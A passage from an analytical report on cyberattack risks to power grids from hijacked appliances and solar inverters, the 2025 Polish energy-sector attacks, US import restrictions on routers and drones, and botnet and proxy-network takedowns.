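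Huang and colleagues objected to the way the 2018 work modeled the grid. It simulated changes in frequency and failures of power lines separately, on different grids, so the line simulation didn't include the effects on generators. The frequency model was very small, with at most nine buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), and it left out load shedding. The line model left out the delay before protective equipment disconnects an overloaded line, a delay that gives the grid time to recover.

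In their reply, Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of simulation and added the missing protections, using a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses. Repeating the earlier attacks caused no blackout, so they devised stronger ones. The most severe of these split the grid into separate islands or set off load shedding, but it remained very difficult to black out the whole system or even a large part of it.

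Even if load shedding contained an attack, many homes could still lose power, so the two results are closer than they first appear. They differ mainly on whether the outage would stay limited and controlled, so that operators could restore power fairly quickly, or spread until they had to restart the whole grid.

The 2019 study covers only one region and does not model local distribution networks in detail. Lakshminarayana and colleagues, who include specialists from Britain's National Grid and its energy regulator, Ofgem, knew of no detailed study of how problems in local networks would spread to the high-voltage grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) also challenges the reassuring conclusion, arguing that an attacker who knew more about the grid could do more harm than the earlier studies assumed.

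In *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity*, Singer, Pandey and colleagues (2023) investigated why experts disagree so much. They surveyed 18 grid specialists and found similar disagreements about several other threats. They then tested five likely causes, including unrealistic grid layouts, attackers with implausible abilities and simulators that omit important processes. Each significantly affected the results. On realistic layouts, appliance attacks were much less feasible than in earlier models.

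More realistic models can also make a threat look larger. Singer and colleagues found that earlier work had underestimated the danger of attackers taking over equipment in substations, the sites where power passes between parts of the grid. This supports prioritizing the protection of utilities' own equipment over concerns about water heaters.

On balance, the 2019 conclusion is more convincing because it comes from a more complete model and Singer and colleagues' tests support it. It also fits the view of an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, who considered such attacks unlikely but thought they could become more likely (Route Fifty, 2019). Homes have added many connected chargers and heat pumps since then, so the reassuring 2019 result needs checking against today's grid.

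### Detecting an attack and limiting the damage

Grid operators could set generators' output so that lines would not overload after a sudden change in demand. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) developed two methods of doing this in *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices*. On a small model of the New England grid, one method raised operating costs by at most 6% and the other by at most 2%. Even 2% is a lot to pay every day against an attack that nobody has seen, though the same precaution would presumably help with some ordinary faults.

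Making appliances harder to switch in unison may be cheaper. Britain requires electric car chargers to wait a random time of up to 10 minutes before responding to certain commands, according to Lakshminarayana and colleagues. The delay spreads out a sudden change in demand, whether an attacker or a programming mistake caused it. An attacker who could replace the charger's software might be able to remove the delay, so it works best alongside secure updates. Appliances could also reduce their consumption when they sense the grid's frequency falling.

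Operators would also need to recognize an attack quickly. In *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids*, Lakshminarayana, Sthapit and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to detect manipulated demand from the readings of sensors that measure the grid's electrical state many times a second. Their method needs no major upgrades to household appliances. They tested it in simulations of grids with 6, 14 and 39 buses, far smaller than the one Huang and colleagues used. In the later overview, Lakshminarayana and colleagues caution that real grids have few such sensors, and that operators can use the data to locate the substation where the trouble began but not the appliances responsible.

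Zhao and colleagues model both defenses together: the defender removes malicious software from devices while the grid's controls counteract whatever the attacker still does. They report better resilience than without these defenses, but again only in simulations of a 39-bus grid.

### Why inverters cause more concern

Switching off inverters cuts the supply of electricity, whereas hijacked appliances can only change demand. An appliance botnet might also need products from dozens of brands, while an intruder in one inverter maker's device cloud could reach many sites. This difference in reach is one of degree, because makers of car chargers and heat pumps also run device clouds.

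Solar power also affects how well a grid can resist disturbances, because panels have no heavy spinning parts to provide inertia. Frequency can therefore change faster on a grid where they have replaced many conventional generators. Batteries can respond very quickly and make up for some of the lost inertia, and British operators are buying faster-acting services for that purpose. The appliance studies modeled changes in demand, so their results don't show what would happen if many inverters shut down.

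A few companies supply much of the inverter market. Huawei alone accounted for 29% of global shipments in 2022, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by TechCentral. In the same article, the European Solar Manufacturing Council estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity in Europe, which would be about 60% of the 338 gigawatts installed at the end of 2024. The estimate combines several makers, so it does not measure how much capacity any one of them could switch off.

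Christoph Podewils, the council's secretary general, said that "all inverter companies" have "something like a kill switch", according to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026). Operators normally use such a function for safety or to stabilize the grid. DW also reports that no one is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

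SolarPower Europe's *New report* (2025) summarizes the most detailed European assessment, a study that the solar trade body commissioned from DNV, a risk management company. DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers, Western as well as non-Western, each controlled enough solar capacity for a targeted attack to have significant consequences for Europe's grid. Based on probability and severity, it rated five areas of risk as medium, six as high and three as critical. The probabilities must rest largely on expert judgment, because so few attacks have been recorded.

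DNV was most worried about small rooftop systems. Experienced utilities often manage large solar plants, and EU cybersecurity law already covers many of those plants. Rooftop systems face weaker rules, even though they connect to the cloud services of manufacturers, installers and service companies. Breaking into one household's system would do little harm, but a company that coordinates thousands of them effectively runs a large power plant.

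A common argument for solar power is that spreading generation over millions of roofs leaves an attacker with fewer large plants to target. DNV counts this as a security benefit, but the study implies that controlling the rooftop systems centrally takes some of it away.

SolarPower Europe wants binding security requirements specifically for remotely controlled solar equipment. It also wants control of the relevant systems to stay within the EU or in countries with equivalent security, a rule modeled on EU data protection law. Companies judged high-risk would have to develop technical safeguards that the authorities would approve and monitor. The proposed location rule resembles Lithuania's limit on remote access but would also cover coordinated rooftop systems.

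Moving control to Europe would make it harder for a foreign government to give orders to the people who run the servers. It would not stop a criminal from breaking into a badly protected server in Germany, so the security requirements would still be needed. Both proposals come from an industry that wants to keep growing, and neither would remove existing panels or inverters. Still, the warning has some credibility because the trade body was publicizing serious weaknesses in its own industry's products.

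The American security agencies describe a more local danger than a widespread blackout. In their determination on inverters, which Martin quotes, they warn of "voltage and stability issues in the local distribution system" and "possibly a power outage".

### The December 2025 attack in Poland

On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They also attacked a manufacturing company and a large plant that produces electricity and heat for almost half a million customers. The attacks came during cold weather and snowstorms. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the national response team's official account, calls them purely destructive and compares them to arson.

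The attackers hit the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. Grid operators lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heat and power plant, security software blocked the destructive program, and customers did not lose heating.

Poland's transmission operator reported no effect on the stability of the national grid. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access that they might have interrupted generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 would not have destabilized the grid at that time. That conclusion applies to those sites under that day's conditions, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if someone shut down far more inverters through a manufacturer's cloud.

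CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, disclosed another attack on the same day, against a smaller heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, which interrupted the plant's combined production of heat and electricity. The plant's operators responded quickly, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

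Maintenance was under way, so the plant's managers at first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the interruption only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. If the plant had been the only target, the incident might have remained on record as a contractor's error. Other attacks with small effects may therefore be missing from the public record.

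Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which analysts connect to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it to a different group with moderate confidence.

The Polish case is good evidence that someone is willing to damage renewable energy sites in winter, but weaker evidence for the main fear about inverters, because the attackers went through the substations. In December 2015, attackers caused a blackout in Ukraine by taking over utilities' own control systems. They disconnected 30 substations and left about 225,000 customers without electricity for six hours, according to Zhao and colleagues. Both cases fit Singer and colleagues' finding that the threat to substations deserves more attention.

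Attacks on solar owners have so far been small. In PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes ‘mainstream’*, Uri Sadot, who leads SolarPower Europe's work on digital technology, mentioned an attack on 22 customers of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis.

### The inverters that stopped working in 2024

The best-known example of a remote inverter shutdown came from a commercial dispute. In November 2024, some inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message that referred to the American brand Sol-Ark and told owners to contact their dealer. Sol-Ark's products contain hardware and software from the Chinese maker Deye. heise online's *Photovoltaics* gives both companies' accounts.

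Deye said that only "a few inverters" had displayed the message and that it had not controlled any of them remotely. Its contracts forbid distributors to sell products in the United States without the required safety certification. According to the company, each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorized and automatically displays the message if the check fails. Sol-Ark said that the affected products were Deye-branded inverters sold without authorization in Puerto Rico and the United States. It denied responsibility but offered the households a possible solution.

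Later accounts were less careful about the cause and scale. According to Utility Dive, Reuters reported that inverters "elsewhere" were also shut down from China, but Deye said no other region was affected. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that Deye had disabled "several" devices during a contract dispute, according to The Washington Post's *Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say*. None of these accounts reports any effect on the grid.

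Even if Deye's explanation is true, there is reason for concern. An automatic check doesn't need anyone in China to act on the day, but the company decided in advance when its products would stop working, and the owners apparently learned of this only when their inverters stopped. A government could demand a similar function for political reasons, although there is no sign in the accounts that one did so here. A maker in any country could build such a check into its products.

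The incident shows that software controlled by a manufacturer can disable installed inverters, but not that Deye could have shut down all its inverters at once or that the grid would have failed if it had.

### Simulations, events and what could be published

| Claim | Main evidence | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hijacked appliances could cause a wide blackout | Simulations, with conflicting results | Whether anyone could control enough of them, and how a real grid would respond |
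| Automatic protections would usually keep an outage limited | A detailed simulation of one North American region | Effects on local networks and on other grids |
| A maker could disable many inverters at once | DNV's assessment and one small incident | How many inverters each maker can actually reach |
| Attackers will try to damage wind and solar sites | The attack in Poland | Who was responsible |
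| A cyberattack can cut power to a large area | The 2015 blackout in Ukraine | Whether attackers could do the same through appliances or inverters |

Real experiments on appliance attacks are lacking, according to Lakshminarayana and colleagues, and no operator will risk a live grid to run them. Utilities could instead give independent researchers confidential access to realistic grid models and publish the general conclusions. Publishing a detailed map of weak points would help attackers, but reporting only whether load shedding contained every simulated event would help them much less. After ordinary disturbances, such as the sudden loss of a power station, utilities could also report whether their protections worked as the models predicted.

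Regulators could require inverter makers to report how much capacity they can control, from which countries, and whether owners can block the connection. Regulators could publish the totals without identifying sites. These totals would measure control directly, while market share is only a rough guide to it. The same reports could list any function that can disable an inverter without its owner's consent, including checks like Deye's. The US Department of Energy has complained of significant difficulty getting manufacturers to disclose what their products can do, according to TechCentral.

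The case of the second Polish power plant is a good reason to publish figures on unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. CERT Polska wants companies to report both. Most unexplained failures will turn out to be faults or mistakes, but without records of them, investigators cannot easily notice that several sites had the same problem on the same morning.

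## Whether import restrictions lower the risk

The American listings could lower the risk by changing which devices people own or by making the country less dependent on foreign factories. Either would take years, because the rules apply to new models and the devices attackers control today are already in people's homes. Police, courts and technology companies have also acted directly against networks of hijacked devices. This works faster, but several of those networks have recovered or been replaced.

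### How quickly the rules reach devices in use

The March listing does not apply to existing routers, so its effect on the routers in use depends on how often people replace them and what they buy instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that routers last five years and owners replace a fifth of them each year. After two years, owners have replaced 40%. But shops can still sell models that the FCC approved before the listing. If these models make up half the replacements, the new rule covers only 20% of the routers in use. The table repeats the calculation for devices that last ten years, still assuming that half the replacements are previously approved models.

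| How long devices last | Time since the rule | Share replaced | Share under the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five years | Two years | 40% | 20% |
| Five years | Five years | 100% | 50% |
| Ten years | Two years | 20% | 10% |
| Ten years | Five years | 50% | 25% |

The results after five years are probably too low, since makers will gradually discontinue their older models.

Data on how long devices stay in use are patchy. Transforma's totals of 21 billion devices in use and 5 billion shipped in 2025 would imply an average life of about four years if the number in use were steady. That number is growing, so some shipments add to the total instead of replacing old devices, and the true average must be longer. The average also covers devices as different as shelf labels and factory machinery. For routers, a better clue is that the FBI was still warning people in 2025 about models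 from 2010 or earlier.

Those very old routers, such as one forgotten in a shop's back office and not updated since 2016, will also be the last to come under the rule, so it is wrong to assume even replacement. The rule will first reach people who buy a new router every few years, whose routers were probably in fairly good shape anyway. The first 20% of routers replaced are therefore likely to account for less than 20% of the risk.

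A router covered by the new rule also needn't be American-made, because many of the Conditional Approvals are for routers built abroad. In the first example, if nine in ten newly authorized routers were foreign-made models with approvals, American-made routers would make up only 2% of those in use after two years.

The FCC can bring more devices under the new rule sooner by taking older models off the market. On June 26, 2026, it moved to bar imports of all equipment from named companies, including models it had approved before listing the companies, according to *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which supports the listings. In the example, a similar step for all foreign-made routers would double the share under the new rule after two years, from 20% to 40%. The FCC has also taken up the idea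 of time limits on equipment authorizations, which could have a similar effect more gradually.

Even this stronger power does not cover use. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FCC can prohibit the import and marketing of models it has already authorized, but the framework does not prohibit people from using them. FDD concedes in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that companies on the Covered List are still present in the American market more than five years after the first listings, partly because so many organizations already use their equipment.

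### What people would have bought otherwise

The fair test of the listing is whether the router an owner buys under it is safer than the one they would have bought without it. A new router is usually safer than the ten-year-old one it replaces, because its maker still fixes its security flaws, but the owner would have got that improvement from almost any new router.

TP-Link can't sell its Wi-Fi 8 routers in the United States. If a customer who wanted one buys an older TP-Link model instead, the same company still controls the updates, so the listing has changed almost nothing. If the customer buys an Asus router with a Conditional Approval, a Taiwanese company controls the updates instead of one with Chinese origins. That could be a gain for anyone worried about Beijing's influence, but restricting TP-Link alone would have achieved it too.

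The customer might also decide to wait. Suppose every owner in the five-year example kept an old router for one extra year because prices were higher or there were fewer models to choose from. Within a year, a fifth of all routers would be more than five years old, and the share would stay there for about four years. If makers stopped issuing updates after five years, those routers would get no more security fixes. The delay would also halve the share of routers that had come under the new rule after two years, from 20% to 10%.

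That is an extreme case, because plenty of people would not wait. But a modest delay is enough to offset a modest improvement, and the old routers become riskier straight away, while any benefit from new ones builds up slowly. The FCC's waivers reduce a related danger by letting makers keep updating foreign-made devices until at least 2029, though a maker can still stop.

There was little sign of a shortage by September 2026. Consumer Reports, quoted in WSOC TV's *Inside the FCC ban on foreign-made robovacs, routers and drones* (2026), thought the changes could eventually affect the choice of products but noted that many approved devices were still available. The continued sale of older models slows the rule's effect, but it also gives people less reason to keep an unsupported router.

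### Effects on the market so far

Drones have been on the list longest, since December 2025, so trade in drones should give the earliest sign of how the market responds. Caixin Global (2026) reports that DJI had 90% of the American market in late 2024, and that in August 2025 Autel, another Chinese company, had 3.8% and the American maker Skydio had 3.1%. Skydio would have to grow about thirtyfold to replace DJI.

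A fall in Chinese drone exports to the United States would be good evidence that the listing hurts Chinese makers, but much weaker evidence that it makes anyone safer. Tariffs could cause part of the fall, and buyers who expected the ban may have stocked up, which would exaggerate the later drop. Drones already in the country also stay in use, and UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, told drone users that they could keep buying and flying models already on the American market, including DJI's. Even if exports collapsed, most drones over American farms would still be Chinese for years.

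For routers, the most visible effects are that TP-Link has been unable to sell its newest products and that cable companies have asked for a waiver. Their trade group, NCTA, petitioned the FCC for one in June 2026 to "prevent disruptions in the availability of broadband" for its members' customers. NCTA wrote that its members were encouraging suppliers to move production to the United States, but that shortages of memory and of substrate, a material used in making chips and circuit boards, "significantly constrain the industry". Techdirt's *Cable Lobbyists Show How Trump FCC's Extortive 'Foreign Router Ban' Isn't Workable* (2026), which quotes the petition, is highly critical of the policy.

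Cable companies want cheap and plentiful routers, so they have a reason to describe the problem in strong terms, but the FCC evidently found it serious enough to act on. It gave NCTA's members a one-year waiver to make changes to foreign-made routers, according to Law360's *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year*, after giving AT&T something similar. Wallsten had criticized the FCC in March for introducing the rule without a broad transition process. The waivers amount to a transition process added afterwards, one petition at a time. They make disruption less likely, but they also mean many Americans will keep receiving much the same foreign-made routers as before.

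The trade association CCIA estimates in *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime* (2026) that requiring domestic production would cost American companies about $4.4 billion over five years, and that the whole system, including other restrictions, would cost them up to $7.7 billion. It also estimates that allowing production in friendly countries would save $4.3 billion.

If those estimates are right, about 98% of the cost of requiring domestic production comes from keeping out products made in friendly countries. The cybersecurity evidence supports that part of the rule least, so the danger of depending on allies for supplies would have to justify nearly all the cost. But $4.4 billion over five years is about $880 million a year, or less than $3 per American, and a government could reasonably pay that for a rule that prevented a serious attack.

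These are forecasts by an interested party, not measured prices. Retail prices would be more direct evidence, but they also reflect tariffs and the memory shortage. Comparing them with prices in Canada or Europe, where the listing doesn't apply but memory is just as scarce, would be a sensible first step towards isolating the listing's effect.

### Approvals, factories and dependence

Critics also object that the government's approval process tests the wrong thing. The questions about ownership and suppliers are somewhat relevant to security, because the answers could reveal that a company on the Covered List supplies a router's chips or that a suspect investor controls its maker. But a router with poorly written firmware could still win approval, and a very secure one could be rejected because its maker doesn't want to open an American factory.

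Supporters reply that dependence on foreign hardware is itself the risk, and that a country which wants its own factories has to make companies build them. They can point to the cable companies' petition as evidence. If an ordinary memory shortage can threaten the supply of routers, a hostile government that deliberately cut off supplies might do more harm.

This is a fair point, but assembling routers in the United States would do little about it. A factory in Mississippi that runs out of imported memory has to stop, just like one in Vietnam. According to Hively (2026), "there isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made." Routers could still comply with the rule, because it doesn't require every part to be American. But a router that counts as domestic can still depend on foreign parts, which leaves the country exposed to the kind of shortage the cable companies described.

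Supporters are also right that a supply chain takes time to build, and it would be unfair to call the router listing a failure after less than nine months. But they should say how they would measure success. The government already collects the information needed, because router makers with approvals must report every quarter on their progress toward American production. It could publish totals without revealing any company's secrets: how many routers American plants assembled, what share of the parts by value came from the United States, and which essential parts still have no American source. If American assembly rises but the share of American parts and the list of missing ones hardly change, the policy will have created assembly jobs without removing much of the dependence on foreign parts.

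### Repairing hijacked routers remotely

The FBI can remotely repair a router that its owner has forgotten about. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced a court-approved operation on TP-Link routers in more than 23 states. Russian military intelligence had taken over the routers and used them to steal passwords and emails. The FBI sent the routers commands that undid the hackers' changes and blocked the way they had got in. It had tested the commands on the affected models, and the department said the routers otherwise kept working normally.

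An import restriction could not have done this, since the routers were already in use. The operation also didn't depend on owners knowing about firmware updates. But it covered only routers in the United States, while the hackers had stolen login details for thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide. An owner can also undo the repair with a factory reset, perhaps without knowing the repair was made. And because the government is altering private property without asking first, the FBI needs a judge's permission and works with internet providers to notify owners.

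Remote repair doesn't seem to deter the hackers much either. The Justice Department had already neutralized a botnet of hundreds of routers controlled by Russian military intelligence in January 2024, and the same service was exploiting TP-Link routers by some point that year. The people behind Volt Typhoon's botnet reacted even faster, trying to rebuild it when the FBI began its cleanup. A repair is still useful because it takes routers away from a group of spies, who then have to spend time and effort replacing them. But the FBI has to develop and test each repair for specific models, so the method suits an espionage network of hundreds or thousands of routers better than a botnet of millions of assorted devices.

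### Seizing the servers behind a botnet

Police usually fight the largest botnets by targeting the servers that send their commands. On March 19, 2026, American investigators seized domains and servers used by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, while police in Canada and Germany pursued the people suspected of running them. The U.S. Justice Department said the four botnets had issued more than 316,000 attack commands in total and that some victims had lost tens of thousands of dollars.

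A successful seizure cuts off every device at once, whatever its brand. But the devices keep the weaknesses that let the attackers in, so another group can capture them. A day after the March operation, FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) was already describing a new botnet. (FastNetMon sells software for detecting floods, so it has a commercial interest in the next threat.)

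Kimwolf didn't go away. Unit 42 found a version built to withstand such seizures that had been active since February, a month before the police acted, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. It is unclear whether the original operators wrote it or someone else borrowed the name. Krebs on Security reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. Canada later extradited him to the United States.

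Cloudflare's count of attacks above 1 terabit per second, a rough measure of the result, rose from 130 in the first quarter of 2026 to 805 in the second, then fell to 251 in the third. Cloudflare's suggestion that police action might explain the fall fits the timing badly, because the surge came in the three months right after police seized the servers. The arrest in May might have made more difference, or the attackers may have changed methods. One company's figures can't settle the cause, but they do show that the seizure didn't stop the large attacks.

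Companies had acted against Kimwolf earlier, without the police. In January, the security startup Synthient published its research on how the botnet was spreading through weaknesses in residential proxy services, and dozens of those services then fixed their networks. According to Krebs, this helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces that network operators found far easier to handle. The fixes closed a route into millions of television boxes without their owners having to do anything.

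### Action against proxy networks

Google acted against the proxy services themselves in 2026. In January it disrupted IPIDEA, a China-based network, and removed millions of devices from it, although parts of the network survived, according to CyberScoop's *Google's disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. On July 2 it acted against NetNut, run by a publicly traded Israeli company. The FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut and its botnet of at least two million devices, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026).

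Spies as well as thieves lost a way to hide their activity. In a single week in June, Google (2026) had seen 316 groups of attackers, some engaged in espionage, using what it suspected were NetNut's devices. A restriction on Chinese suppliers might have kept out some of the infected boxes, but it would not have applied to the Israeli company in the middle of this trade.

Google also learned from the January action that proxy operators who lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it, so their customers may hardly notice. Google concluded that it would have to disrupt several connected networks to have a lasting effect. It can also automatically disable known proxy software on Android devices that have its security protection, but many of the cheap boxes common in botnets lack that protection.

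The November action against Videostrong's boxes may do more, because other criminals depended on them. Experts expect it to cut the botnet's operators off from more than 10 million other compromised devices, besides the 1.3 million boxes in the botnet. Google has also fixed the weakness that Videostrong used to get around its tests, which should make it harder to sell new boxes infected in the same way. It is too early to say how much of this will last.

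The best long-term measurement comes from an older case, Google's action against Glupteba, a botnet made up mainly of Windows computers. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports 78% fewer infected machines a year later. Some operators had resumed work elsewhere, including on connected devices. Google was measuring the effect of its own action, and Windows computers get updates and antivirus scans that a television box does not, so 78% is probably near the upper end of what to expect for connected devices.

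### Internet providers and replacement schemes

Internet providers can block traffic between infected devices and the servers that control them. Such blocking cut infected devices off from their instructions as the Aisuru botnet grew from about 50,000 to 200,000 active devices a day within weeks, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. The operators then changed tactics, and the Kimwolf botnet appeared.

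Providers are better placed to deal with the devices themselves. They can trace Aisuru's traffic to a customer, and they own many of the routers in their customers' homes, which they can update or replace. But if malware is removed from a device without fixing the vulnerability, another botnet generally takes over the device within minutes. A lasting fix requires an update, or a new device if the maker no longer provides updates.

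The United States already pays for replacements in one case. ABI Research's *The Covered List is Not Practicable for Regulating IoT Devices* describes a federal program that helps communications providers with up to 2 million customers remove and replace prohibited equipment. There is no list of approved substitutes, so a provider could install new equipment and later find it on the Covered List too. The program does not help households replace old routers.

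A household scheme would not have to be expensive. If a basic router cost $80, the $880 million a year that CCIA expects the domestic production rule to cost would pay for 11 million of them. This comparison only shows scale, since CCIA's figure is a cost to companies, not to the public budget, and covers more than routers. A scheme limited to models past their end of life would remove the routers that Volt Typhoon relied on without waiting for their owners to buy new ones.

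Many owners would ignore such an offer, as they ignore firmware updates. Providers could reach some of them by sending a replacement to customers whose old routers they can identify. The new routers would also need replacing once their support ran out. The government could delay this by buying only models whose makers promise a long period of free security fixes.
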